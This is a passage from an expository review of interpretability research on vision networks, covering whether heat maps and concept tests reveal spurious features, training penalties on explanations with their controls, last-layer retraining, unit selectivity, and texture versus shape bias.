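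They compared 15 kinds of heat map with an ideal map that marked only the background. On the structural similarity index, where unrelated noise scores about 0 and identical maps score 1, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which had done so well in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, scored below 0.08. A more lenient ideal used each method's own map of the empty background. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against it, but a high score mainly meant that adding the animal had changed the map little.

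Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the maps marked the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the network. They more firmly rejected other defective networks, including one trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they saw wrong answers. A network with a spurious feature may not give wrong answers until it is used outside the laboratory.

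In that study, every picture contained the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the engineer doesn't know which pictures to examine. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to pictures of one class. To check whether a network had learned the signal, they added it to pictures of other classes. They counted the network as faulty if its prediction switched to the signal's class for more than 85% of these pictures, and as clean if it switched for fewer than 10%.

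These are the similarities for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean networks on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

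With a tagged X-ray, the maps marked the tag when the network relied on it. They also marked it to a considerable extent when the network ignored it, so an engineer could easily conclude that a network relied on the tag when it didn't. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but gave the most false alarms, as expected from a method that tends to reproduce the input image.

The last row represents an engineer who has only ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. But they count similarities below 0.4 as weak, so by that standard three of the methods did produce different maps for faulty and clean networks. The difference may still be useless in practice, because the engineer has no clean network for comparison and the maps of two clean networks may differ just as much.

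Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also found this comparison hard to interpret. In a trial with simple drawn shapes, perfect heat maps scored 0.991 on it and random noise scored 0.996. They replaced it with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network is faulty. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks and tested the classifier on networks it had not seen. Using heat maps, its accuracy was 80% for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise across the whole picture. It did well even on pictures of the affected class that lacked the signal.

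Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a fault that people don't see. But the classifier had learned from many labelled examples of the same fault. An engineer who could supply those examples would already know what to look for, so the result doesn't show that this method can detect an unfamiliar fault.

A heat map is especially limited when the object the network relies on is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to the training pictures. When it mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, Grad-CAM could not mark the missing patch. The researchers instead looked for the training picture that had most influenced the answer, and mapped which of its pixels were responsible. This map marked the patch. Explanations based on influential training pictures also did best in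 Cardozo and colleagues' test, with accuracies of 80% to 89%.

### Faults without a location

Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps could not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. The blur did have a location, but as with the two kinds of fox, marking the place doesn't show which of its properties matters. Some faults have no location at all. Suppose that one hospital's camera gives every picture a reddish cast, and that a network's score is simply the average red value. For an invented picture of four pixels, two common methods give:

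| | Barn | Field | Sky | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value, including the cast | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The plain gradient is the same at every pixel, so its map looks blank. Integrated gradients assigns half of the total to the barn, so an engineer might conclude that the network detects barns. Both calculations are correct, but a score for each pixel can't show that the picture as a whole is too red.

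One alternative is to test the data for a specific shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses classifiers that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate the COVID-19 cases in a dataset from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in any of three collections that medical professionals had assembled. But someone has to think of a property before building a detector for it, and a shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a given network uses it.

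### Asking about a feature by name

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, examines the network itself. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as grass, and others that don't, and records a layer's activity for each. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by that activity. This gives the concept vector *v*, the direction in the layer's activity that leads from the pictures without the concept towards those with it.

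For each picture *x* of a class *k*, the computer calculates how the class's score S_k would change if the layer's activity *a*(x) moved slightly in this direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which the score would rise:

TCAV = (number of pictures in class *k* with ∇S_k(a(x)) · v > 0) / (number of pictures in class *k*)

Suppose that *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and that the gradients for four photographs of cows are (1, 0), (0.5, −0.2), (−1, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their dot products with *v* are 0.6, 0.14, −0.2 and 0.8. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score for grass and "cow" is 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of each product, not the size of the effect, so 0.14 counts as much as 0.8.

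Because the user supplies the concept, TCAV can test what the network uses and not only where it is in the image. In principle, a set of blurred pictures could define blur as a concept. In the 2022 experiments, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it did not detect the blur even when they tested for it. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of faulty and clean networks were statistically indistinguishable, so the scores gave no sign that a concept was missing from the list.

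TCAV also has trouble with features that occur together. If most cows stand on grass, the direction for grass may partly be a direction for cows. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a test that allows for this by holding the true label fixed. Among photographs of cows, does the network's score depend on whether there is grass? In symbols, a feature *x* is relevant to the score *s*, given the label *y*, if

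P(s | x, y) ≠ P(s | y)

The researchers tried this on a tiny CNN that separated pictures of a box from pictures of a cross. Seven small patterns appeared only in the boxes, and all seven correlated almost perfectly with the output. The network had a single filter, so they could check which pattern it used. The test picked out that pattern and rejected the other six.

The test needs only the network's outputs and a measurement of the feature, so it can be used even for features that no heat map can mark. In one classifier of everyday photographs, an object's vertical position was relevant for 51 of 80 classes and its horizontal position for only 10, probably because training had included mirrored pictures. In a classifier of skin lesions, the symmetry of the outline was relevant to the score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but the test found no such effect for melanoma.

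Holding the label fixed doesn't always separate the features a network uses from those that occur alongside them. If photographs of cows on grass also tend to contain fences, a network that uses only the grass will seem to use fences too. And if every cow stands on grass, there are no cows off grass to compare them with. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, that the user must name the feature first, and suggest using heat maps to find candidates.

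The 2022 study shows how much it helps people to be told in advance about possible spurious signals. In the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. Some were told about possible signals beforehand and others were not. A control group saw only the classifier's answers, and another group saw the training pictures that had influenced each answer most. The table gives median ratings. A good explanation should lower the rating of a faulty network.

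| Explanation | Clean network, not warned | Clean network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty network 3, compared with 4 in the control group. The explanations made them less confident in the network, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. This suggests that explanations help people confirm a suspicion more than form one, at least for these methods and these participants. A radiologist who knows what a hand X-ray should contain might notice more.

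### Automatic searches

If people struggle to notice unexpected faults, a computer could list everything a network relies on and flag what seems suspicious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries this on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The method traces which internal concepts contribute to which others and counts how often they occur together in photographs. It flags a concept if the network relies on it for a class but the concept rarely accompanies that class in unbiased photographs. It flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

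Earlier researchers had already found both by inspection. Rediscovering them is encouraging, but two cases don't show how often the method succeeds. The method also depends on the photographs used for counting. If most of the hummingbirds in them are at feeders, it will seem normal for a feeder to appear with a hummingbird.

Other recent methods automate part of the work. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) checks one picture at a time, removing patches to find those that strongly affect the answer. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) can locate several shortcuts that appear in different places in different pictures, and tests them by intervening on those regions. But it starts from sensitive attributes that the user already knows, so it doesn't show whether there is a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

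To measure a success rate, someone would have to plant faults in some networks, leave others clean, and test a method on all of them without giving it any information about the faults. The clean networks are needed to measure how often the method reports a fault that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that the risk of a false discovery grows with the number of possible explanations. A search that tests 500 concepts for one class at the usual 5% level will flag about 25 by chance if the network uses none of them.

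Even when an explanation correctly shows that a network uses feeders to recognize hummingbirds, a person must still judge whether that feature is wrong, because a feeder may be a good clue in a garden and a bad one in a forest.

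## Does correcting a network through its explanations give it better features?

Once somebody has judged that a network shouldn't recognise hummingbirds by their feeders, an engineer can try training it on more photographs of hummingbirds without feeders, but these may be hard to find. Another option is to use the explanation in training, by penalising the network whenever its heat map marks a feeder. According to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), a review by Weber and colleagues sorts such methods by what they change, such as the training data, the loss, the gradient or the model itself.

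### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the loss. The user marks the pixels in a training picture that shouldn't matter. For a picture with true label *y*, training then minimises

loss = −log p_y + λ Σ_d A_d × (∂(Σ_k log p_k)/∂x_d)²

Here p_k is the probability that the network gives to label *k*, A_d is 1 if the user marked pixel *d* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second is large if a small change to a marked pixel would change the probabilities, so it penalises high scores for marked pixels on a plain-gradient heat map. The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues shrank the gradient at irrelevant pixels rather than raising it at relevant ones, because a network that is already certain can have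 a small gradient everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at a relevant pixel should be.

A model with two inputs shows what the penalty does to the weights. Let x₁ measure how cow-like an animal's shape is, and x₂ how much grass surrounds it. The label *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Each input equals *y* plus independent random noise, with a variance of 1 for the shape and 0.25 for the grass, so grass is the better clue in the training photographs. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its gradient with respect to x₂ is simply w₂. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, training minimises the average of

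(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λw₂²

The table gives the solutions. The last column is the output for a cow on sand (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1), which should be positive.

| λ | w₁ (shape) | w₂ (grass) | Squared error in training | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, the model classifies the cow on sand as a camel. As λ rises, the model relies less on grass and more on shape, and the answer becomes correct. But the training error triples, because the penalty suppresses a clue that works on the training photographs. Someone who chose λ by testing on similar photographs would therefore choose 0. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms of the loss are roughly equal, and found that missing this by a factor of ten did little harm.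 With a much larger λ, the penalty outweighed the labels and the network's predictions were no better than guesses.

The penalty affects only the inputs that the user marked. Suppose a third input is an exact copy of the grass measurement and nobody marks it. Then w₂ falls to zero, the third weight becomes 0.67, and the model behaves as it did before. Real pictures contain many such copies, like the clues to the hospital spread across Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

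Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. A small fully connected network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in the test. When training penalised reliance on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits. The experiment favours the method, because the squares are easy to mark and don't overlap the digits.

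A second experiment used tiny pictures that could be classified equally well by two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. The network always learned the corner rule, but switched to the other when Ross and colleagues penalised its use of the corners. Marking the corners in about 5% of the pictures was enough, or in only 50 pictures (0.2%) if every training batch included some of them.

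### Other maps, other penalties

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits a label's score, layer by layer, into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part from everything else. Training then penalises the first part if the group should not matter. The calculation runs forwards through the network, like an ordinary prediction, so it needs much less memory than the gradient penalty, which requires the gradient of a gradient.

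Their main test concerned skin cancer. About half of the harmless lesions in a public collection had a coloured patch in the picture, and none of the malignant ones did. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by their colour, penalised them, and averaged three training runs:

| Training | AUC, test pictures without patches | AUC, all test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
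| Ordinary, leaving out pictures with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

On pictures without patches, the new penalty improved on ordinary training by 0.02, but simply discarding the affected training pictures gave half of that gain. The gradient penalty made the network worse. Because of memory limits, Rieger and colleagues trained it in small batches with a low learning rate, so the comparison may understate how well it works. The choice of test pictures is a more serious problem, because a network that relies on patches is most dangerous when a patch lies beside a cancer, and the collection contains no such picture. Pasting patches onto the malignant lesions would have tested this case.

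In another experiment, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test pictures had the colours inverted. An ordinary CNN got 0.2% of them right. A user can't mark colour with a mask because it has no location, but a single pixel can carry colour without shape, so Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition to penalise the contributions of single pixels. This raised accuracy to 31.0%, a real improvement, though more than two thirds of the answers were still wrong. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. But on digits with grey squares, which a user can mark, the gradient penalty raised a CNN's accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, slightly more than contextual decomposition did.

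Marking every irrelevant pixel by hand is expensive. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used rectangles drawn around the objects instead, on two collections of everyday photographs. Their loss rewards the share of the positive heat that falls inside the box:

share = (positive scores inside the box) / (all positive scores)

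If the scores add up to 6 inside the box and 4 outside, the share inside is 0.6. Some earlier losses rewarded even heat across the whole marked area, which is a bad target for a box because its corners usually contain background. With this loss, the network can use any part of the box. Rao and colleagues report that networks trained with it concentrated on the objects, even when only 1% of the training pictures had boxes.

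More heat inside the box is weak evidence of a better network, since the loss trains the network to put it there. Stronger evidence comes from a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training pictures, every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land, but in the test pictures both kinds of bird appeared equally often over each background. Rao and colleagues found that a small number of boxes improved accuracy on this version.

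### A clean map with the fault still there

In the two-input model, the gradient is the weight, so a smaller gradient always means less reliance on grass. In a network with ReLUs, saturation can separate the two. Let *x* be the brightness of a tag, which is 0 when there is no tag and 2 when there is one. Two ReLUs can compute

max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 1.5)

The result is 0 without the tag and 1 with it, so the network can use the tag freely. But the function is flat at both values, so a gradient penalty on the tag would be zero, and the heat map would be blank there.

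Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) raise this worry more generally in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Other researchers had shown how to alter a network so that its heat maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same. Anders and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the loss can't guarantee that the network uses its inputs differently. The danger is greater in training than in ordinary use, because gradient descent lowers the loss by whatever route is easiest, and changing the map may be easier than finding another way to recognise the object.

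Correcting a network through its explanations can change the features it uses as well as the explanation map. In the experiment with grey squares, accuracy recovered on pictures whose squares were random, and changing the map alone could not have done this. Evidence that the correction worked can come from a test that changes the suspected feature in the picture, but not from the repaired map itself.

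### Removing an artefact

Anders and colleagues proposed two remedies that use explanations only to find an artefact, such as a watermark, and to separate the pictures that have it from those that don't. Neither remedy trains the network on heat maps.

One remedy spreads the artefact around. If a watermark appears only on photographs of cartons, it predicts the label "carton". The engineer pastes it onto photographs of other classes, where it predicts nothing, and continues training. The other remedy needs almost no training. The engineer finds a direction *v* for the artefact in a layer's activity, as TCAV does for a concept. An additional step in the network then resets the activity along that direction to its average in clean pictures:

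a' = a − (v · a − v · z) v

Here *a* is the layer's activity for the current picture, *z* is the average for clean ones, and *v* has length 1. Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8), a = (3, 4) and v · z = 1. Then v · a = 5, the step subtracts 4*v*, and the new activity is (0.6, 0.8). The step also removes anything else the network stored along *v*. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to *v*. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) found that this assumption fails in practice, because groups of directions which that method had identified as artefacts still carried some legitimate evidence, especially evidence against a label.

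To test the first remedy, Anders and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 on 100 classes, with and without the pasted artefacts. They then measured accuracy on the ordinary validation photographs and on copies that all had the artefact. This is a good design because both networks got the same additional training and the test changed the picture itself.

The results varied by artefact. When Chinese characters from the carton photographs were added to every picture, the corrected network did clearly better than the comparison network. With the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle, the comparison network's accuracy fell sharply, and correction brought it back up to about 50%. A watermark on photographs of garbage trucks had barely affected either network, so their results were almost the same. The correction did not visibly lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

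They also added the artefact as a direction inside the network instead of pasting it onto the picture. The corrected networks then did much better on all four artefacts tested, but the test used the same direction as the training. If that direction doesn't match the real artefact, a network can learn to ignore the direction and still be misled by the artefact. Anders and colleagues suspected this had happened for the ocarina class, where the heat maps still marked the coloured pattern they had tried to remove.

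### Random regions work as well

The strongest evidence against training with explanations comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. These models often answer without using the picture. If most training questions that begin "How many" have the answer "two", a model can do well by answering "two" to all of them. The VQA-CP dataset tests for this by using different patterns of answers in the training and test questions.

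Two methods, HINT and SCR, tried to make models look at the picture by training their gradients to favour the regions that people had indicated as relevant. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Regions that training favoured | HINT | SCR |
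|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, the same throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

People's knowledge of where to look did not improve accuracy. The different versions of each method also got the same questions right or wrong in about 90% of cases or more, so they probably improved for the same reason.

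Shrestha and colleagues think the reason is that the additional term disturbs training and makes the model forget which answers are common. On VQA-CP, where those patterns change, forgetting them helps. On a related dataset where they stay the same, both methods lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers then built a regulariser that uses no regions at all. It adds a second loss that treats every possible answer as wrong, including the right one. For a right answer with probability *p*, the two losses together are

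−log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. The model can still rank the right answer first, because the other answers go towards zero, but it can't become confident in it. This reached 48.9% when they applied it to only 1% of the training data.

The study also measured how often the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones. This happened for about 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. Both figures are low, but they are higher than when the methods were trained with random or irrelevant regions. Training with the relevant regions improved the maps a little, but this made no difference to accuracy.

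Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, partly defend these methods. VQA models receive a list of features extracted from the picture, and the extraction is often wrong. A person may mark the region with a dog when nothing in the features for that region indicates a dog, so using that region can't help the model. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this problem, the methods became much more effective. That may explain why relevant regions brought no advantage, but it doesn't restore the original claim that the earlier gains came from using the right regions.

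Any claim of this kind therefore needs a control that uses the wrong regions. The simplest control swaps the masks between pictures, which keeps their sizes and typical positions but breaks the link to the content. The control needs its own tuned λ, since a penalty that is too weak or too strong would make it too easy to beat. Only the improvement over the swapped masks can count as a benefit of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a model that really uses the picture should do well on the test without fitting the training data drastically worse. Some drop is expected even when the correction is genuine, as in the two-input model, where training error rose when the model stopped using the grass.

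The objection is weaker for the tiny pictures with two rules, where the effect clearly depended on which pixels Ross and colleagues penalised. When they penalised everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training pictures, compared with almost 10,000 for ordinary training. When they penalised the corners, it needed more pictures than some of the other versions, and with small training sets it did worse than an ordinarily trained network. But Ross and colleagues note that penalising the gradient at every pixel can also improve a network, so even the gains on the digits with grey squares would be more convincing if compared with results from randomly placed masks.

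### Heat maps as rewards

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language models, which write text about pictures. It trained two such models, with about 3 and 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, each with reasoning and an answer, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A response earns one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format, and a third for the share of its heat map that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant region of the picture. The heat map traces how the picture contributed to the answer through the written reasoning.

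Across nine benchmarks, the larger model scored about 1.5 points higher on average than a model trained the same way but without the reward for the map. More than half of that gain came from SalBench, which tests finding the odd one out among similar objects. The average gain on the other eight was about 0.8 points. The share of heat inside the box rose from 25% to 30%, so most of the heat still fell outside it.

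A version with only the map reward, and none for correct answers, did almost as well as the full one. It averaged about 0.8 points more than the version with rewards for correct answers and format. Perhaps a model that looks in the right place tends to answer well. But we would see the same result if the boxes hardly mattered and some side effect of the training caused the improvement. Gong and colleagues observe, for example, that their method made the written reasoning shorter and less repetitive. They compared several kinds of heat map and several combinations of rewards, but did not train a version with random boxes, which would distinguish between these explanations.

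In one test, adding noise to the relevant region lowered the new model's accuracy more than the original model's, which suggests that the new model relies more on that region. But the original model had none of the additional training, so the test doesn't show that the map reward caused the difference.

### Learning a feature or weighting it

All of these methods assume that the fault lies in what the network has learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that it often lies elsewhere. The last layer of a classifier computes each label's score as a weighted sum,

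S(x) = Σ_i w_i h_i(x)

The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features h_i that the earlier layers supply, plus a constant. A network may classify a cow on sand as a camel because no h_i represents the shape of a cow, or because the last layer gives too little weight to features that represent it well.

The researchers first trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds pictures in which 95% of the birds had the expected background. Each test group paired a type of bird with a background, such as waterbirds over land, and the network's accuracy in its worst group was 73.8%. When the researchers put the same birds on plain grey, accuracy in the worse class rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. A network that had never seen a bird on an unexpected background improved from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognise the birds, but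 the background could outweigh the bird in their predictions.

The remedy is therefore to keep the trained network but replace its last layer with one fitted on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. Background doesn't predict the label in this set, so giving it weight wouldn't improve the new layer's predictions. Similarly, in the two-input model, if grass is equally common around cows and camels, the best weights are 0.5 for shape and 0 for grass, the same as with a very strong penalty.

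The table compares this with Group DRO, which trains the whole network while giving more weight to the group it does worst on. CelebA is a set of portraits in which the network must recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training pictures show blond men.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
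| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Fitting a last layer takes minutes on one graphics card, even for ImageNet, while Group DRO requires training the whole network several times to find good settings. The averages fall because they reflect the mix of pictures in training, where the background is a useful clue.

This approach uses no heat maps, but someone must know that the background is the problem before assembling the balanced pictures. An engineer could learn this from an explanation, but there is little evidence that also training on the heat map then helps.

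Retraining the last layer can't help if the network hasn't learned the feature. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for such cases using pictures with an easy digit on top and a harder image below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, networks relied on it entirely and misclassified every picture in the worst group, where the digit and the lower image conflicted. A new last layer could still identify the lower image with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than the digit above it. When just 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, the network learned the cars and trucks well too.

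When shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies images by shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new last layer to pictures without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. The existing features contained some information about shape that the network had underused, but most of the change required new features. Both changes also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new layer and to 60.3% with full training.

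Two of the methods described earlier may give better predictions, but they do so by changing how the network uses its existing features. In the skin-cancer experiment, Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers and trained only the fully connected ones, so the penalty could not have improved the convolutional features. Anders and colleagues removed a direction from a layer's activity, which left every feature up to that layer unchanged.

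The coloured digits are a better candidate for a newly learned feature, because there the penalty acted on the whole CNN from the start and colour predicted the label perfectly. But Kirichenko and colleagues found, on their own version of coloured digits, that a new last layer could classify by shape almost as well as possible, even when fitted to networks that had misclassified every picture in the worst group. One could test whether a penalty produces new features by fitting new last layers to the penalised network and to an ordinary one, using the same balanced pictures for both. If the two do equally well, the penalty changed only the weighting of existing features.

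## Are features that people can understand also better features?

Penalties on heat maps correct one suspected fault at a time. If features that people understand also tended to work better, an engineer could push a whole network towards such features and expect fewer faults, including unnoticed ones. Comparisons between existing networks give mixed hints. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between capability and readability in six transformers, while Cammarata's modernised InceptionV1 had readable units almost throughout its last layer. Because those networks differ in many ways at once, experiments that change the features and then measure performance are more informative.

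### Removing selective units

A unit that responds to a single class of photograph is easy to describe. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this property with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 2/4 = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

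They then removed units by fixing their activity at zero, and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, so the selective channels mattered less, if anything. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, which often raises accuracy, makes channels less selective. They warned that we might learn little about how a network works by studying highly selective units.

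Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), including three of the researchers behind *Network Dissection*, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel for waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Such losses are easy to miss in the overall figure, because a drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

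For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 changes will often look bad by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why the classes that lost accuracy matched the pictures of what each channel detected. A channel's selectivity also predicted how much its removal would hurt the worst-affected class. The two sets of results are compatible because a selective channel does a lot for a few classes, while an unselective one may do a little for many.

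### Training with more or less selectivity

Neither experiment shows whether a network benefits from having selective units. Removing a unit tests a network that was trained with that unit in place. Also, if two units both detect beds, removing either one may have little effect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) mentions a study in which removing several units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial, although removing one at a time had not.

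Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimised

loss = cross-entropy − α × (average selectivity)

so that a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. They averaged the index within each convolutional layer and then across layers, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained normally had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

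On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity didn't improve accuracy, but it did little harm. A ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had merely shifted from single units to combinations of units, which the penalty doesn't measure. The most selective combinations they found had become less selective too.

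This is good evidence against a simple rule that more selective units make a better network. It is weaker evidence about readable units, because a unit can be readable without being selective for a class. Suppose a unit detects grass, and five of ten classes usually appear on grass. If it averages 3 for those five and 0 for the rest, its selectivity is only about 0.38, although "grass" describes it perfectly. An edge detector would score even lower. Rewarding selectivity in every layer might therefore stop early units from detecting edges that are needed to recognize all the classes. However, Leavitt and Morcos report similar results when the term is applied to only the first three or last three layers.

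The effect of selectivity also depends on what "better" means. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos found that less selectivity made networks more robust to natural disturbances of the image but less robust to adversarial attacks. The 2023 paper's own experiments suggest that selective units matter most in the first few passes through the training data. If so, they might be necessary for learning but of little use afterwards.

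### Shape and texture

Another idea is that a network should use the cues that people use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures in which two cues conflict. They gave a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A ResNet-50 labelled the result "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

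They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories and showed them to ten people and four CNNs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

A network can score well on ImageNet by relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, and it still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network reached only 10.0% on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape in 81% of the conflicts between shape and texture.

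| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection score on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

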